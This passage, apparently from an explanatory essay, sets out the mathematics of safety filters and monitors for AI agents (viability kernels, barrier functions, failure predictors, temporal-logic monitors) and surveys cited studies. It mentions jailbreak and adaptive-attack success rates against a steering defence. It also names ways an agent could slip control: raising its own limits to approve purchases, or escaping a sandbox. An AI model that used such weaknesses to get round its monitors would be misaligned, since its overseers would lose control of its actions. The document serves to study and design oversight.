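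Unlike a ban on raising the outflow, this rule can require the agent to make a cut. If the balance is $4,200 and the agent keeps the outflow at $500, it starts the next day with $3,700 and *h* = 200. Keeping the outflow at $500 again would reduce *h* to −300 and make the harm unavoidable, so the monitor has to make the agent cancel something, even if the agent proposes no change.

### Surprises and opponents

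The account assumes that only the agent's decisions affect what happens. For most agents, other events matter too, such as price rises, network failures or the actions of a hostile person. Whether harm can still be avoided from a given state may therefore depend on events the agent doesn't control.

The cautious approach is to require a response that works whatever happens within stated limits. Hsu and colleagues describe this as a game between a controller trying to avoid harm and an opponent trying to cause it. Let *g*(*x*) be the margin of the permitted set, and let *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*) be the next state when the controller chooses *u* and the opponent chooses *d*. Starting from *V* = *g* at the end of a fixed number of steps, the algorithm works backward:

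*V*ₖ(*x*) = min { *g*(*x*), max over *u* of min over *d* of *V*ₖ₊₁(*f*(*x*, *u*, *d*)) }

*V*ₖ(*x*) is the smallest margin the controller will have to accept between step *k* and the end if both sides play as well as they can. As the number of steps grows, *V* settles, and the states where it is at least zero form the kernel that holds against every opponent. This works like the deletion algorithm but gives each state a number instead of a yes or no. For the account without surprises, *V* settles at *h*.

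Now suppose one unexpected bill of up to $300 may arrive on any day. The monitor has to keep another $300 in reserve until the bill arrives, so the condition becomes *b* − *r*(*r* + 100)/200 ≥ 2,300. At $4,200 with an outflow of $500, the agent may no longer keep its subscriptions as they are and has to cut spending on them.

If a bill of even $1 could arrive every day forever, the kernel is empty, because the account has no income and enough bills would exhaust any balance. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on what the designer lets the opponent do. Hsu and colleagues also consider guarantees that allow a small probability of failure. They regard these as suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner but worry that in driving they might not protect against rare and extreme events.

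### The least restrictive rule

A *safety filter* is a monitor that passes the agent's proposed action if it is safe and otherwise replaces it. Hsu and colleagues call a filter perfect, or least restrictive, if it overrides only actions that would immediately take the system out of the kernel. Such a filter passes every action in *R*(*x*) and replaces any other action with one from *R*(*x*).

In theory, such a filter makes neither kind of error if the run starts in the kernel and nothing is random. The filter only lets through actions that keep the run in the kernel, where every state is permitted and has a safe next action, so the run never reaches harm. It overrides only actions that would lead to a state from which every course of action ends in harm, so no override is a false alarm.

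The second half of this argument fails when the filter guards against an opponent. It then blocks actions that would end in harm only in the worst case, which usually does not happen. In the account with a possible $300 bill, the monitor forces a cut at $4,200 even if the bill never arrives. Some of its interventions will therefore be false alarms by the ordinary definition, though a designer may think the added safety justifies them.

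*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent trained by trial and error with a perfect filter in place can eventually perform as well as the best possible agent that never causes harm. The proof assumes that such a filter exists, that the surroundings follow fixed rules and that training starts inside the kernel, the set of states from which harm can be avoided. The paper also reports experiments in which simulated cars were trained with two imperfect filters. One filter simulated a fallback before each action and allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The other relied on a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than training without a filter. The first filter had a great advantage in these tasks because a stationary car was always safe.

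Hobbs and colleagues describe a real case from aviation. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A collision avoidance system then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system could safely wait that long because engineers know how an F-16 flies, the ground does not move, and pulling up reliably avoids it.

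### Four conditions for a perfect filter

The least restrictive rule is guaranteed to avoid needless interventions only if the monitor has an exact model of the system, full knowledge of its current state, a correct definition of harm and a fallback that always works.

A wrong model can make the filter intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. If the user's salary of $3,000 will arrive tomorrow but the model contains no income, the filter needlessly blocks the new subscription at $4,200. If the model leaves out an annual fee, the filter may let the agent spend money that the account will need. Models learned from data are especially unreliable in unfamiliar situations. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a robot whose learned model, given a scene unlike its training data, predicted that the robot would jump from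 the edge of failure to a safe position. A filter that relies on such a prediction will not intervene.

A filter may also lack information about the present. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With only an ordinary camera, it failed in 85% of 20 trials. When an infrared camera was added, it succeeded every time. That success is not very surprising, because the infrared camera had also supplied the labels for overheating, but the failures show that a least restrictive filter can often fail when it can't measure the quantity that determines whether harm occurs.

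When a filter has poor information, a designer can make it more cautious, but it then blocks harmless actions. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, calculate the minimum number it must block. They group together situations that the filter treats alike and count the safe actions that share a group with an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per group can refuse an unsafe action only by refusing the whole group, so if it lets none of the recorded unsafe actions through, it must refuse all of these safe actions too.

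The same thing happens in the account if the monitor has data on the balance but not the outflow. At $4,200, a $100 increase is safe if the outflow is anywhere from zero to $400 and unsafe if it is $500. The monitor can't distinguish these six cases, so it has to refuse the increase in all of them or risk letting the balance fall below the floor in one. More careful tuning would not help, because the monitor would still lack the outflow data it needs.

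The definition of harm can also be wrong. The account's unsafe set depends only on the balance. If one of the subscriptions pays for the user's health insurance, a filter that cancels it to protect the $2,000 leaves the user uninsured, even though the filter works as designed. The kernel calculation can't reveal this mistake because it takes the unsafe set as given. A definition that is too broad makes the filter steer the agent away from harmless states.

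Finally, the kernel is correct only if the fallback acts without delay or error. An account with $3,500 and an outflow of $500 is on the boundary. Its balance settles at exactly $2,000 if the cancellations begin on time, but at $1,500 if the first one goes through a day late. Pandya and colleagues found a related problem in a filter they had trained to protect a simulated car. The filter detected only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback would fail to recover. It let the agent go too far because it overestimated the fallback's ability to bring the car back.

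### Agents working with software, money and people

These conditions are hard to meet even for physical machines. Hsu and colleagues write that nobody can compute a least restrictive filter for most robots of practical interest. Engineers can at least write down the physical laws that aircraft and cars obey, but no such equations exist for the surroundings in which an agent with a command line and a payment service works.

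In software, the state can include every file, running program and access right on a machine, as well as other machines on the network. The agent can also write new programs, and Alan Turing's 1936 work on the limits of computation shows that no general method can determine in advance whether an arbitrary program will ever perform a given action. A sandbox makes the problem smaller by limiting what a program can reach, but the designer then has to be sure that programs can't escape it.

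Money is easier to model because balances and prices are numbers, but an agent may see only part of what it owes. A free trial can turn into a paid subscription, and a hotel can charge a card days after the guest has left. Recovery often depends on someone else, since a company has to process a cancellation and a seller has to agree to a refund.

People are the hardest part to model because they react to what the agent does. Suppose an agent can email a confidential document to a colleague in an ordinary office, where people are neither opponents nor completely trustworthy. If the designer treats the colleague as an opponent who might forward the document to anyone, the filter has to block every such email. If the designer assumes that colleagues are trustworthy, the guarantee fails as soon as one of them is not.

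Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, call surroundings like these open environments, where designers cannot list all the relevant situations in advance. Industrial safety standards deal with this by specifying the conditions under which a system must work safely, and they call for a way to detect when the system is leaving those conditions and a controlled fallback when it does. Hsu and colleagues make a similar point in defence of safety guarantees, which are meant to rule out certain failures under stated conditions, not to ensure absolute safety.

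It makes sense to use an exact kernel for the small part of a language-model agent's work that follows simple arithmetic, such as spending commitments and perhaps disk space or a limited supply of requests to an outside service. The calculation for the account took a few lines because the designer had fixed every rule. For the rest of the agent's work, the monitor can only estimate where the boundary lies, and waiting until the last recoverable state to intervene leaves no room for error in that estimate.

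Waiting also makes interventions abrupt. Hsu and colleagues warn that if an agent keeps pushing toward the boundary, a filter of this kind may switch back and forth between the agent's actions and its own, causing erratic motion. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared a least restrictive filter, designed to interfere as little as possible, with a gentler one in assisted race driving. The gentler filter intervened more smoothly and better preserved the human driver's sense of control.

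## Limiting how fast an agent may approach the boundary

A least restrictive filter lets a car drive toward a wall at full power, then brakes as hard as it can at the last moment. A designer can make the monitor act earlier and more gently by limiting how fast the margin may shrink, with a stricter limit closer to the boundary. A *control barrier function* is a margin function with such a limit. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) surveys the theory and its use in cars, drones and walking robots.

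### A speed limit that tightens near the boundary

Let *h* be a margin that is zero or more exactly in the set that the system must not leave. It is a control barrier function if, in every state, at least one available action satisfies

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. The designer chooses α, a function that is zero when *h* is zero and grows with *h*. A common choice is α(*h*) = *kh*, where *k* is a positive constant. The margin can then shrink quickly when it is large, but only slowly when it is small and not at all on the boundary.

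The set is invariant under this condition because at *h* = 0 the condition becomes Nagumo's test, d*h*/d*t* ≥ 0. If α(*h*) = *kh*, invariance also follows directly, because the margin at time *t* is at least *h*(0)e^(−*kt*), which shrinks but never reaches zero.

For the car that can accelerate or brake by at most one unit, the kernel's margin was *h* = 2*d* − *v*², and it changed at the rate −2*v*(1 + *a*). The barrier condition therefore allows only accelerations with

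*a* ≤ *kh*/(2*v*) − 1

Suppose *k* is 0.5 and the car is moving toward the wall at speed 4. At a distance of 20, the margin is 24 and the car may accelerate at up to 0.5. At a distance of 10, the margin is 4 and the car has to brake at 0.75 or more. At a distance of 8, the margin is zero and only full braking is allowed. A least restrictive filter would allow full acceleration at distances of 20 and 10.

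Some older methods required d*h*/d*t* ≥ 0 everywhere, so that the margin could never shrink. The car would have to brake fully whenever it moved toward the wall, however far away the wall was. Ames and colleagues call such conditions overly strong and describe the barrier condition as minimally restrictive, because any controller that keeps a closed and bounded set invariant satisfies it for some choice of α. But a designer has to fix α in advance, and a cautious choice rules out some safe actions.

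The condition also applies outside the set. When *h* is negative, −α(*h*) is positive, so the margin has to grow. The controller therefore brings the system back if noise or a modelling error pushes it across the boundary.

### Choosing a margin that the agent can affect

A barrier condition can only select among actions that affect how the margin changes. The car's distance from the wall does not work as the margin, because it shrinks at the rate *v* whether the driver is braking or accelerating. The subscription account has the same problem if the margin is *b* − 2,000, because tomorrow's balance will be *b* − *r* whatever the agent decides today. A limit on how fast the balance falls therefore could not distinguish a new subscription from a cancellation.

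Ames and colleagues describe two remedies. One extends the condition to how quickly the margin's rate of change varies, which acceleration does affect. The other simulates a fallback manoeuvre from the current state and takes the lowest value the original margin reaches along the way as the new margin. In the account example, if the fallback is to make the fastest possible cuts, the new margin is the distance from the kernel's boundary, *h* = *b* − *r*(*r* + 100)/200 − 2,000. Unlike the plain balance, this margin responds at once to the agent's choice.

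### The condition for an agent that acts in steps

Agents that act in separate steps need a version of the condition without rates. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, use one equivalent to

*h*(next) ≥ (1 − γ)*h*(now)

where γ is a number from 0 to 1, the largest share of the margin that the agent may use up in one step. After *K* steps, the margin is at least (1 − γ)^*K* times its starting value, so it cannot become negative and the set is invariant.

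With γ = 1, the condition only requires the next margin to be zero or more. If *h* measures the distance from the kernel's boundary, this is the least restrictive filter. With γ = 0, the margin may never shrink. The designer chooses a value between these extremes.

### Replacing an action that fails the test

When the agent proposes an action that breaks the limit, the standard filter substitutes the closest action that respects it. If *u*₀ is the agent's proposal, the filter finds the *u* that minimises

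‖*u* − *u*₀‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

For many machines, the condition is linear in *u*, so a computer can solve this problem quickly. If the driver at distance 10 in the example presses the accelerator, the filter brakes at 0.75, the least braking that the condition allows. The version for separate steps can be harder to solve, because the allowed actions may not form a simple shape.

A language-model agent usually chooses among tool calls, which have no natural distance between them. It makes no sense to ask which permitted call is nearest to "delete this folder". The monitor can instead work through a list:

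1. It calculates the state that the proposed call would produce and passes the call if *h*(next) is at least (1 − γ)*h*(now).
2. If the call fails, the monitor tests the substitutes that the designer has provided for this kind of call, in order of preference.
3. It carries out the first substitute that passes. If none does, it starts the fallback policy.

The list must include doing nothing, and the monitor must test it like any other action, because the account's existing charges may break the limit on their own. If the agent proposes increasing the outflow, the monitor first tries keeping it as it is. If that fails, the monitor tries a maximum cut, which always passes.

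### The account with a speed limit

Suppose the account holds $6,000 and the daily outflow is $500, so the margin *h* is $2,500. Adding another $100 subscription would reduce *h* to $1,400 by the next morning, keeping the outflow at $500 would reduce it to $2,000, and cutting the outflow would leave it at $2,500.

At γ = 0.2, the next margin must be at least 0.8 × $2,500 = $2,000. Keeping the outflow unchanged just meets this minimum, but adding the new subscription does not, so the monitor blocks it. At γ = 0.5, the next margin must be at least $1,250, so the monitor allows the subscription.

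In general, the monitor allows the agent to keep the outflow only if γ*h* is at least *r*, and to raise it only if γ*h* is at least 2*r* + 100. The table shows the consequences for an outflow of $500, except in the last column, which covers all 671 recoverable states in the earlier calculation, with balances up to $10,000 and outflows up to $1,000.

| γ | Lowest balance for keeping $500 | Lowest balance for raising to $600 | States that allow an increase |
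|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $4,000 | $4,600 | 545 |
| 0.5 | $4,500 | $5,700 | 447 |
| 0.2 | $6,000 | $9,000 | 271 |

At γ = 0.2, the monitor blocks an increase in 274 states where the account would remain recoverable, just over half of the states in which an increase is safe. At $6,000, for example, an agent could start the subscription, begin cancelling the next day and finish with $3,400, so intervening would be a false alarm. If the model of the account is exact and cancellations always work on time, these false alarms add no protection, because the monitor with γ = 1 also keeps the balance from falling below $2,000.

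Approaching the boundary more slowly helps when something goes wrong. Suppose an agent starts with $6,000 and tries to keep all its subscriptions for as long as possible. With γ = 1, the monitor leaves it alone for five days, then forces five cuts in a row, and the balance stops at exactly $2,000. With γ = 0.2, the monitor also forces five cuts, but on days 2, 4, 6, 9 and 15, and the balance stops at $2,400. If the first forced cut goes through a day late, the agent loses another $500 in both cases. That takes the balance below the floor with γ = 1, but with γ = 0.2 it only reduces the margin from $2,000 to $1,500, which leaves the monitor plenty of time to correct the course.

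### A slow approach remains possible

The condition limits how fast an agent approaches the boundary but does not stop it from getting close. An agent that starts with a $2,500 margin and uses the permitted fifth of what remains each day would have about $268 left after ten days, $29 after twenty and $3 after thirty. It would pass every check, but by day thirty a mistake of a few dollars would be enough to cause harm.

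In the account, the margin cannot get quite that small, because the outflow changes in steps of $100. Once *h* is below $500, even one $100 subscription would use up more than a fifth of it, so the monitor forces the agent to cancel everything. Most margins have no smallest step. For example, an agent filling a disk could write ever smaller files and get arbitrarily close to the limit.

A small γ gives people more time to notice the trend, but recognising it requires a test that looks at many steps together, and the barrier condition compares only the present margin with the next one.

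### When the model is slightly wrong

Suppose that on each step something the monitor did not foresee can reduce the margin by up to *d*. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) established for systems in continuous motion that a bounded disturbance of this kind enlarges the set that the controller keeps invariant. The system may cross the original boundary, but only by a limited distance. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, give the version for separate steps:

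*h* ≥ −*d*/γ

The proof is that if the margin is now at least −*d*/γ, then after the next step it is at least (1 − γ)(−*d*/γ) − *d*, which equals −*d*/γ. A designer who wants to protect the original boundary can therefore subtract *d*/γ from the margin and apply the condition to the remainder.

With *d* = $30, the guarantee allows the margin to fall to −$30 at γ = 1 but to −$150 at γ = 0.2. The more cautious setting permits a larger violation because γ also sets how fast the system must return to the set. Outside the set, the system has to recover only a share γ of the shortfall on each step, so when γ is small, new disturbances can arrive faster than the system makes up for the old ones.

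This guarantee assumes that the system can regain margin, as a car does when it backs away from a wall. The account has no income, so every unplanned charge is a permanent loss. If charges of up to $30 can arrive every day for 30 days, they could total $900 and use up a $150 reserve in five days. So the monitor has to start with $900 in reserve, and can release $30 each day as the remaining exposure shrinks.

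The same distinction applies to an agent's other resources. Deleting temporary files frees disk space, so a reserve based on *d*/γ may be enough. An agent cannot undo spending money or revealing secrets, so the reserve for these must cover the total loss over the run.

A trustworthy value of *d* is hard to find for the language model's own mistakes. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey the use of language models in physical control systems and propose treating a model's errors as disturbances. They assume only that large errors are improbable, and they allow for heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. Without an upper limit on the errors, the guarantee *h* ≥ −*d*/γ does not apply.

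### Random disturbances and the length of the run

If disturbances are random and have no upper limit, no filter can guarantee safety forever, because Cosner and colleagues explain that a large enough disturbance will eventually push the system out of any bounded set in a single step. It is more useful to ask how likely this is within a given number of steps.

Their 2023 paper adapts an older result by Harold Kushner. Suppose that the margin can never exceed *M*, and that the barrier condition holds on average, so that the expected value of *h*(next) is at least (1 − γ)*h*(now) in every state. If the run starts with margin *h*₀, then in the simplest case

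probability of leaving the set within *K* steps ≤ 1 − (*h*₀/*M*)(1 − γ)^*K*

The proof relies on Ville's inequality, which is easiest to see in gambling. If a game gives no advantage and forbids debt, a player who starts with $10 has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding more than $100. Cosner and colleagues apply this to a quantity built from the margin:

*W*ₖ = *M*/(1 − γ)^*K* − *h*ₖ/(1 − γ)^*k*

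1. *W*ₖ is never negative during the run, because *h*ₖ is at most *M*.
2. It does not rise on average, because the margin satisfies the barrier condition on average.
3. If the margin becomes negative at any step, *W*ₖ exceeds *M*/(1 − γ)^*K*.
4. By Ville's inequality, the chance of this is at most *W*₀ divided by *M*/(1 − γ)^*K*, which works out to the bound above.

The table gives the bound for runs that start with the largest possible margin.

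| γ | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.2 | 89.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These figures are upper limits on the risk, and the true risk may be far lower. For a run that starts with half the maximum margin, the formula gives a limit of 50% before the agent takes a step. Cosner and colleagues call the bound quite conservative compared with their simulations. At γ = 0.2, the bound is useless for an agent that runs for hundreds of steps, but it shows how quickly a guarantee can weaken as the run gets longer, even if the monitor applies the same rule at every step.

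Better information about the disturbances gives a much tighter bound. The 2024 paper by Cosner and colleagues uses Freedman's inequality, which accounts for how much the margin varies from step to step and how far it can fall below its expected value in one step. Suppose the maximum margin is 10, the present margin is 7 and the margin is not expected to fall. Over 100 steps, the simple bound on the risk is 30%. If no step can take the margin more than 1 below its expected value and the standard deviation per step is 0.2, Freedman's inequality lowers the bound to about 1.6%. This works for a walking robot, whose stumbles have a limited size, but not for an agent that can delete a database in one call, because a single step could use up the entire margin.

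A monitor that is unsure of the present state can also overestimate the margin by using an average. Suppose it knows only that the daily outflow is either $400 or $600, with equal probability. For the average outflow of $500, the formula gives $1,500 in unavoidable charges. But it gives $1,000 for $400 and $2,100 for $600, an average of $1,550. Using the average outflow therefore overestimates the expected margin by $50. Cosner and colleagues correct for this error by requiring a larger margin. In their simulation of a four-legged robot on a narrow path, the corrected filter produced fewer and smaller violations than the ordinary one.

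### How safe each step has to be

Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, start from the risk of a single step. If every step satisfies the barrier condition with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever has happened before, the system stays safe for *H* steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^*H*. To keep the risk for the whole run below ε, it is enough that

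δ ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/*H*)

To keep the total risk to 1% over 100 steps, the probability of failing the condition at each step can be at most about 1 in 10,000. Over 500 steps, the limit is about 1 in 50,000. Unlike the bound from Ville's inequality, this one does not depend on the starting margin.

Such small probabilities are hard to establish. If the designer knows only the mean and variance of the next margin, Mestres and colleagues require the mean to exceed the condition's minimum by √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations. For δ = 1 in 10,000, that is about 100 standard deviations. If unplanned charges in the account had a standard deviation of $10, the monitor would need to hold back about $1,000 beyond what the ordinary condition requires. If the designer also knew that the charges followed a normal distribution, $40 would be enough.

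The calculation also assumes that the disturbance at every step comes from the same distribution, regardless of state or time. This is plausible for gusts of wind against a drone, but a language-model agent that has misread its instructions may repeat the mistake on every step, and its errors may become more frequent in unfamiliar situations. A small error rate measured on ordinary steps would then underestimate the risk of a run that has already gone wrong.

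*Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) applies the barrier condition to a probability instead of a physical margin. At each step, the monitor estimates the chance that the system will stay safe over a fixed period ahead. The expected fall in this estimate by the next step is limited to a share of its surplus above a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 90%, the estimate is 98% and the permitted share is a quarter, the expected fall can be at most two percentage points. This keeps the expected chance of safety over the coming period above 90% throughout the run. The risk can still build up over many such periods, and the method needs a model to calculate the probabilities. The researchers tested it on a simulated car keeping its lane on slippery roads. The language model only translated the user's wishes into a definition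 of safety and settings for the controller.

### Keeping a fixed clearance

The simplest way to keep the margin from becoming tiny is to move the boundary. The account monitor could protect a balance of $2,300 instead of $2,000, so an agent that used up its apparent margin would still be $300 above the original limit. A designer can also make the monitor restore lost margin. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a mathematical model of a language model producing text, where the margin is the difference between a toxicity threshold and the score a classifier gives the text.

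Their filter uses a *barrier Lyapunov function*, a penalty that grows without limit as the margin approaches a minimum clearance *c*. One version is

*V*(*h*) = log(*h*/(*h* − *c*))

The designer also sets a target clearance above *c*. The filter requires the margin to grow when it is below the target and lets it shrink at a limited rate when it is above. In the mathematical model, the margin never falls below the smaller of its starting value and the target. The proof assumes that the filter can correct the system continuously and as strongly as necessary.

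Singh and colleagues compared this filter with an ordinary barrier filter in 150 simulated runs, using a model that processed only two tokens (units of text). The minimum clearance from the toxicity threshold was 0.1 and the target was 0.3. The median closest approach to the threshold was 0.340 with the new filter and 0.080 with the ordinary one. No run crossed the threshold with either filter, but 1.3% of the runs with the new filter came closer than the minimum clearance, possibly because the simulation applied corrections at intervals instead of continuously. The new filter also needed much stronger corrections, with an average effort of 24.2 compared with 0.43.

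The researchers then added disturbances designed to push the text over the threshold. At a strength of 0.10, the text crossed it in 55% of runs with the ordinary filter and 18% with the new one. At 0.20, the figures were 78% and 65%, so the clearance helped much less against the larger disturbance. The paper makes no claims about deployed language models, and results from a model with two tokens would not support such claims.

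In the subscription account, no action increases *h*, so an agent could not follow the rule that the margin must grow. The only clearance available there is a fixed reserve, which the monitor has to protect from the start.

### Steering a language model's internal state

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, tested a barrier method on real language models with between 1.5 billion and 9 billion parameters. Their system, BarrierSteer, acts on the hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text so far inside the model. It works in three stages:

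1. The researchers collect hidden states from safe and harmful responses. Every state from a harmful response counts as unsafe, even if the harmful part comes later.
2. They train small neural networks to give safe states a positive score and unsafe states a negative one. The scores serve as margins.
3. As the model writes, BarrierSteer checks the scores at each token. If the combined score is negative, it makes the smallest change to the hidden state that satisfies the barrier condition.

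A formula gives the correction directly, so each one takes only 2.4 milliseconds. The researchers tested nine known methods of tricking a model into harmful answers, using requests kept out of the training data. The attacks' average success rate fell from 51.2% to 0.8% on Ministral-8B and from 19.5% to zero on Gemma-2-9b. An adaptive attack, which optimised its prompts against the defended model, still succeeded 19.6% of the time on Ministral-8B and 53% on Gemma-2-9b.

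The strength of the steering corresponds to *k* in the condition d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*kh*. BarrierSteer intervenes only when the score is already negative, so a larger value makes the hidden state return faster. The results for the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B, show the cost:

| Steering strength | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Refusals on a test of harmless prompts | Score on a general knowledge test |
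|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No steering | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7% |
| 0.01 | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% |
| 0.1 | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% |

Tran and colleagues recommend a strength of 0.01 because it stops many attacks with few extra refusals. But even at that strength, the model's score on a school mathematics test fell from 24.9% to 13.0%, while the other three models lost less than two percentage points.

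BarrierSteer and the barrier Lyapunov filter both measure how harmful a text is, and neither experiment included tool calls, so they don't show that a monitor can keep an agent's actions safe. The harm of an action often depends on facts outside the text. Identically worded orders for the same subscription are recoverable when the account holds $6,000 and ruinous when it holds $4,200. A classifier trained on harmful and harmless responses is not trained to separate these cases. BarrierSteer's guarantee also covers only the hidden states, and it depends on whether the networks learned the right boundary.

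In the physical systems that Du and Chan survey, the language model usually stays outside the fast control loop. It slowly updates goals and limits, while a conventional controller and safety filters handle each movement. They consider the lack of formal stability proofs for such combinations the field's central open problem. A monitor for the subscription account can divide the work the same way, with the language model choosing subscriptions and a few lines of arithmetic checking *h*. But the model should not be able to adjust the limits, though some supervisors in the survey may, because an agent that can raise γ or lower the $2,000 floor can approve its own purchases.

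## Predicting violations when the agent's dynamics are unknown

A designer cannot calculate the viability kernel without exact rules like those of the subscription account, but may have records of past runs or a copy of the agent that can generate new ones. A monitor can use either to estimate the probability that the current run will end in harm.

### Probable harm and avoidable harm

The viability kernel contains the states from which harm is still avoidable, and it doesn't depend on how the agent tends to behave. A predictor estimates what this particular agent will probably do, so it may predict harm from a state inside the kernel.

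Suppose the account holds $6,000, the daily outflow is $500, and the agent has raised the outflow by $100 every day so far. A predictor that has learned this pattern forecasts a balance of $1,500 after six days and raises an alarm at once. But the state is well inside the kernel, and a least restrictive filter would allow two more increases and force a cut only on the third day. The predictor's alarm is two days early, and it is false if the agent was about to start cancelling.

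The opposite disagreement occurs when the account holds $3,900 and the agent will keep its $500 of subscriptions for one more day, then cancel them as fast as it can. A predictor that looks three days ahead forecasts balances of $3,400, $2,900 and $2,500, so it raises no alarm. But unless the agent starts cancelling immediately, a shortfall on the sixth day is unavoidable by the next morning. The three-day forecast first includes that shortfall on the fourth morning, three days too late to prevent it.

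A longer forecast would have solved this problem. If the model is exact, every doomed state is certain to lead to harm, so an accurate predictor with an unlimited horizon would also give a probability of 100%. In practice, the horizon has to cover the time between the last chance to act and the appearance of harm, which is six days in this example.

The monitor can use the predictor's risk estimate to judge whether the agent is likely to need an intervention, and the kernel's information about recoverability to decide how long it can wait before intervening.

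### Warnings that come too late or were not needed

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) measured how often a predictor of failure warns in time. They studied a robot arm controlled by OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The robot succeeded in about half of 500 simulated attempts at ten household tasks. The researchers trained a simple predictor on the model's internal activity. They then estimated the chance of success at saved moments in the runs by resetting the simulator to those moments and letting the robot try again. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which this estimate stayed at 10% or less.

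The table shows the results on 95 runs that the researchers had kept out of training.

| Predicted chance of failure that triggers an alarm | Successful runs with an alarm | Failed runs with an alarm before the point of no return | Median lead time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 70% | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 90% | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

When the predictor waited until it was nearly certain, it failed to raise an alarm in time for two thirds of the failures. The retries used the same robot model, so a better controller or a person might have rescued the task from a later state. The point of no return in this experiment is therefore where this agent could no longer recover, and the edge of the kernel may be further on.

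An agent may also correct a mistake without help. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs by agents that operated websites and desktop programs. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure city into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake and returned to the airline's page. The agents corrected 725 errors, or 55% of the errors in desktop tasks and 33% of the errors in web tasks. The median correction took two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, but the longest took 78.

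Duan and colleagues also trained a predictor to tell, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would fix it. Depending on the agent's language model, the predictor identified between 59% and 75% of the errors that the agent did not fix. Most of the agent's errors do little harm while the monitor waits. But waiting could be ruinous if the agent is about to wire money to the wrong account, even if the agent would notice the mistake two steps later.

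Acting on an accurate forecast does not always help. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a predictor that rated a failing run as riskier than a successful one about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the monitor either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the conversation. On questions that required several research steps, these interventions cut one model's success rate from 64% to 38.5% or lower.

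The reason is that an intervention can rescue a failing run but also disrupt a successful one. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail without a monitor, *r* the share of those that the monitor rescues, and *d* the share of successful runs that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a pilot test on simulated household tasks, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so interventions could help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and the best statistically significant gain in the full test was 2.8 percentage points. These experiments measured failed tasks. A designer who wants to prevent serious harm may accept many ruined tasks for each disaster avoided, but still has to count them.

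### Keeping track of what a rule still requires

To predict a violation, a monitor must track how close the run already is to one. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) describes a system, TRAC, in which a language model recognises events and a logical formula keeps track of what the rule still requires. This extends formal monitoring to rules about free text, because a language model can detect, for example, a warm greeting in a message.

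TRAC states its rules in *linear temporal logic*, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "always", ○ means "at the next step" and ∨ means "or". One of the rules in a text-based cooking game forbids the agent from taking the knife unless it chops, slices or dices something within the next four steps. If *take* stands for taking the knife and *cut* for any of the three ways of using it, the rule is

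□(*take* → ○(*cut* ∨ ○(*cut* ∨ ○(*cut* ∨ ○*cut*))))

After each step, the monitor rewrites the formula. It replaces facts about the present with true or false, removes one ○ from each requirement about the next step, and keeps the original rule in force. This is how the obligation changes in one run:

1. The agent takes the knife. The labelling model marks *take* as true, and the remaining obligation is *cut* ∨ ○(*cut* ∨ ○(*cut* ∨ ○*cut*)), which leaves four steps.
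2. The agent opens the fridge. *Cut* is false, so *cut* ∨ ○(*cut* ∨ ○*cut*) remains, with three steps left.
3. The agent takes a carrot, which leaves *cut* ∨ ○*cut*.
4. The agent examines the carrot, which leaves only *cut*.
5. If the agent now chops the carrot, it has met the obligation, and only the original rule remains. If it does anything else, the obligation becomes false and the monitor reports a violation.

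The monitor doesn't have to search the earlier record, because the formula contains everything from the past that matters to the rule. The monitor can also show a person which rule the agent broke and which steps led to the violation. Alamdari and colleagues prove that if the labels are correct, the monitor reports a violation only when no continuation of the run could satisfy the rule. In rare cases, rewriting the formula doesn't reveal that the outcome is already settled.

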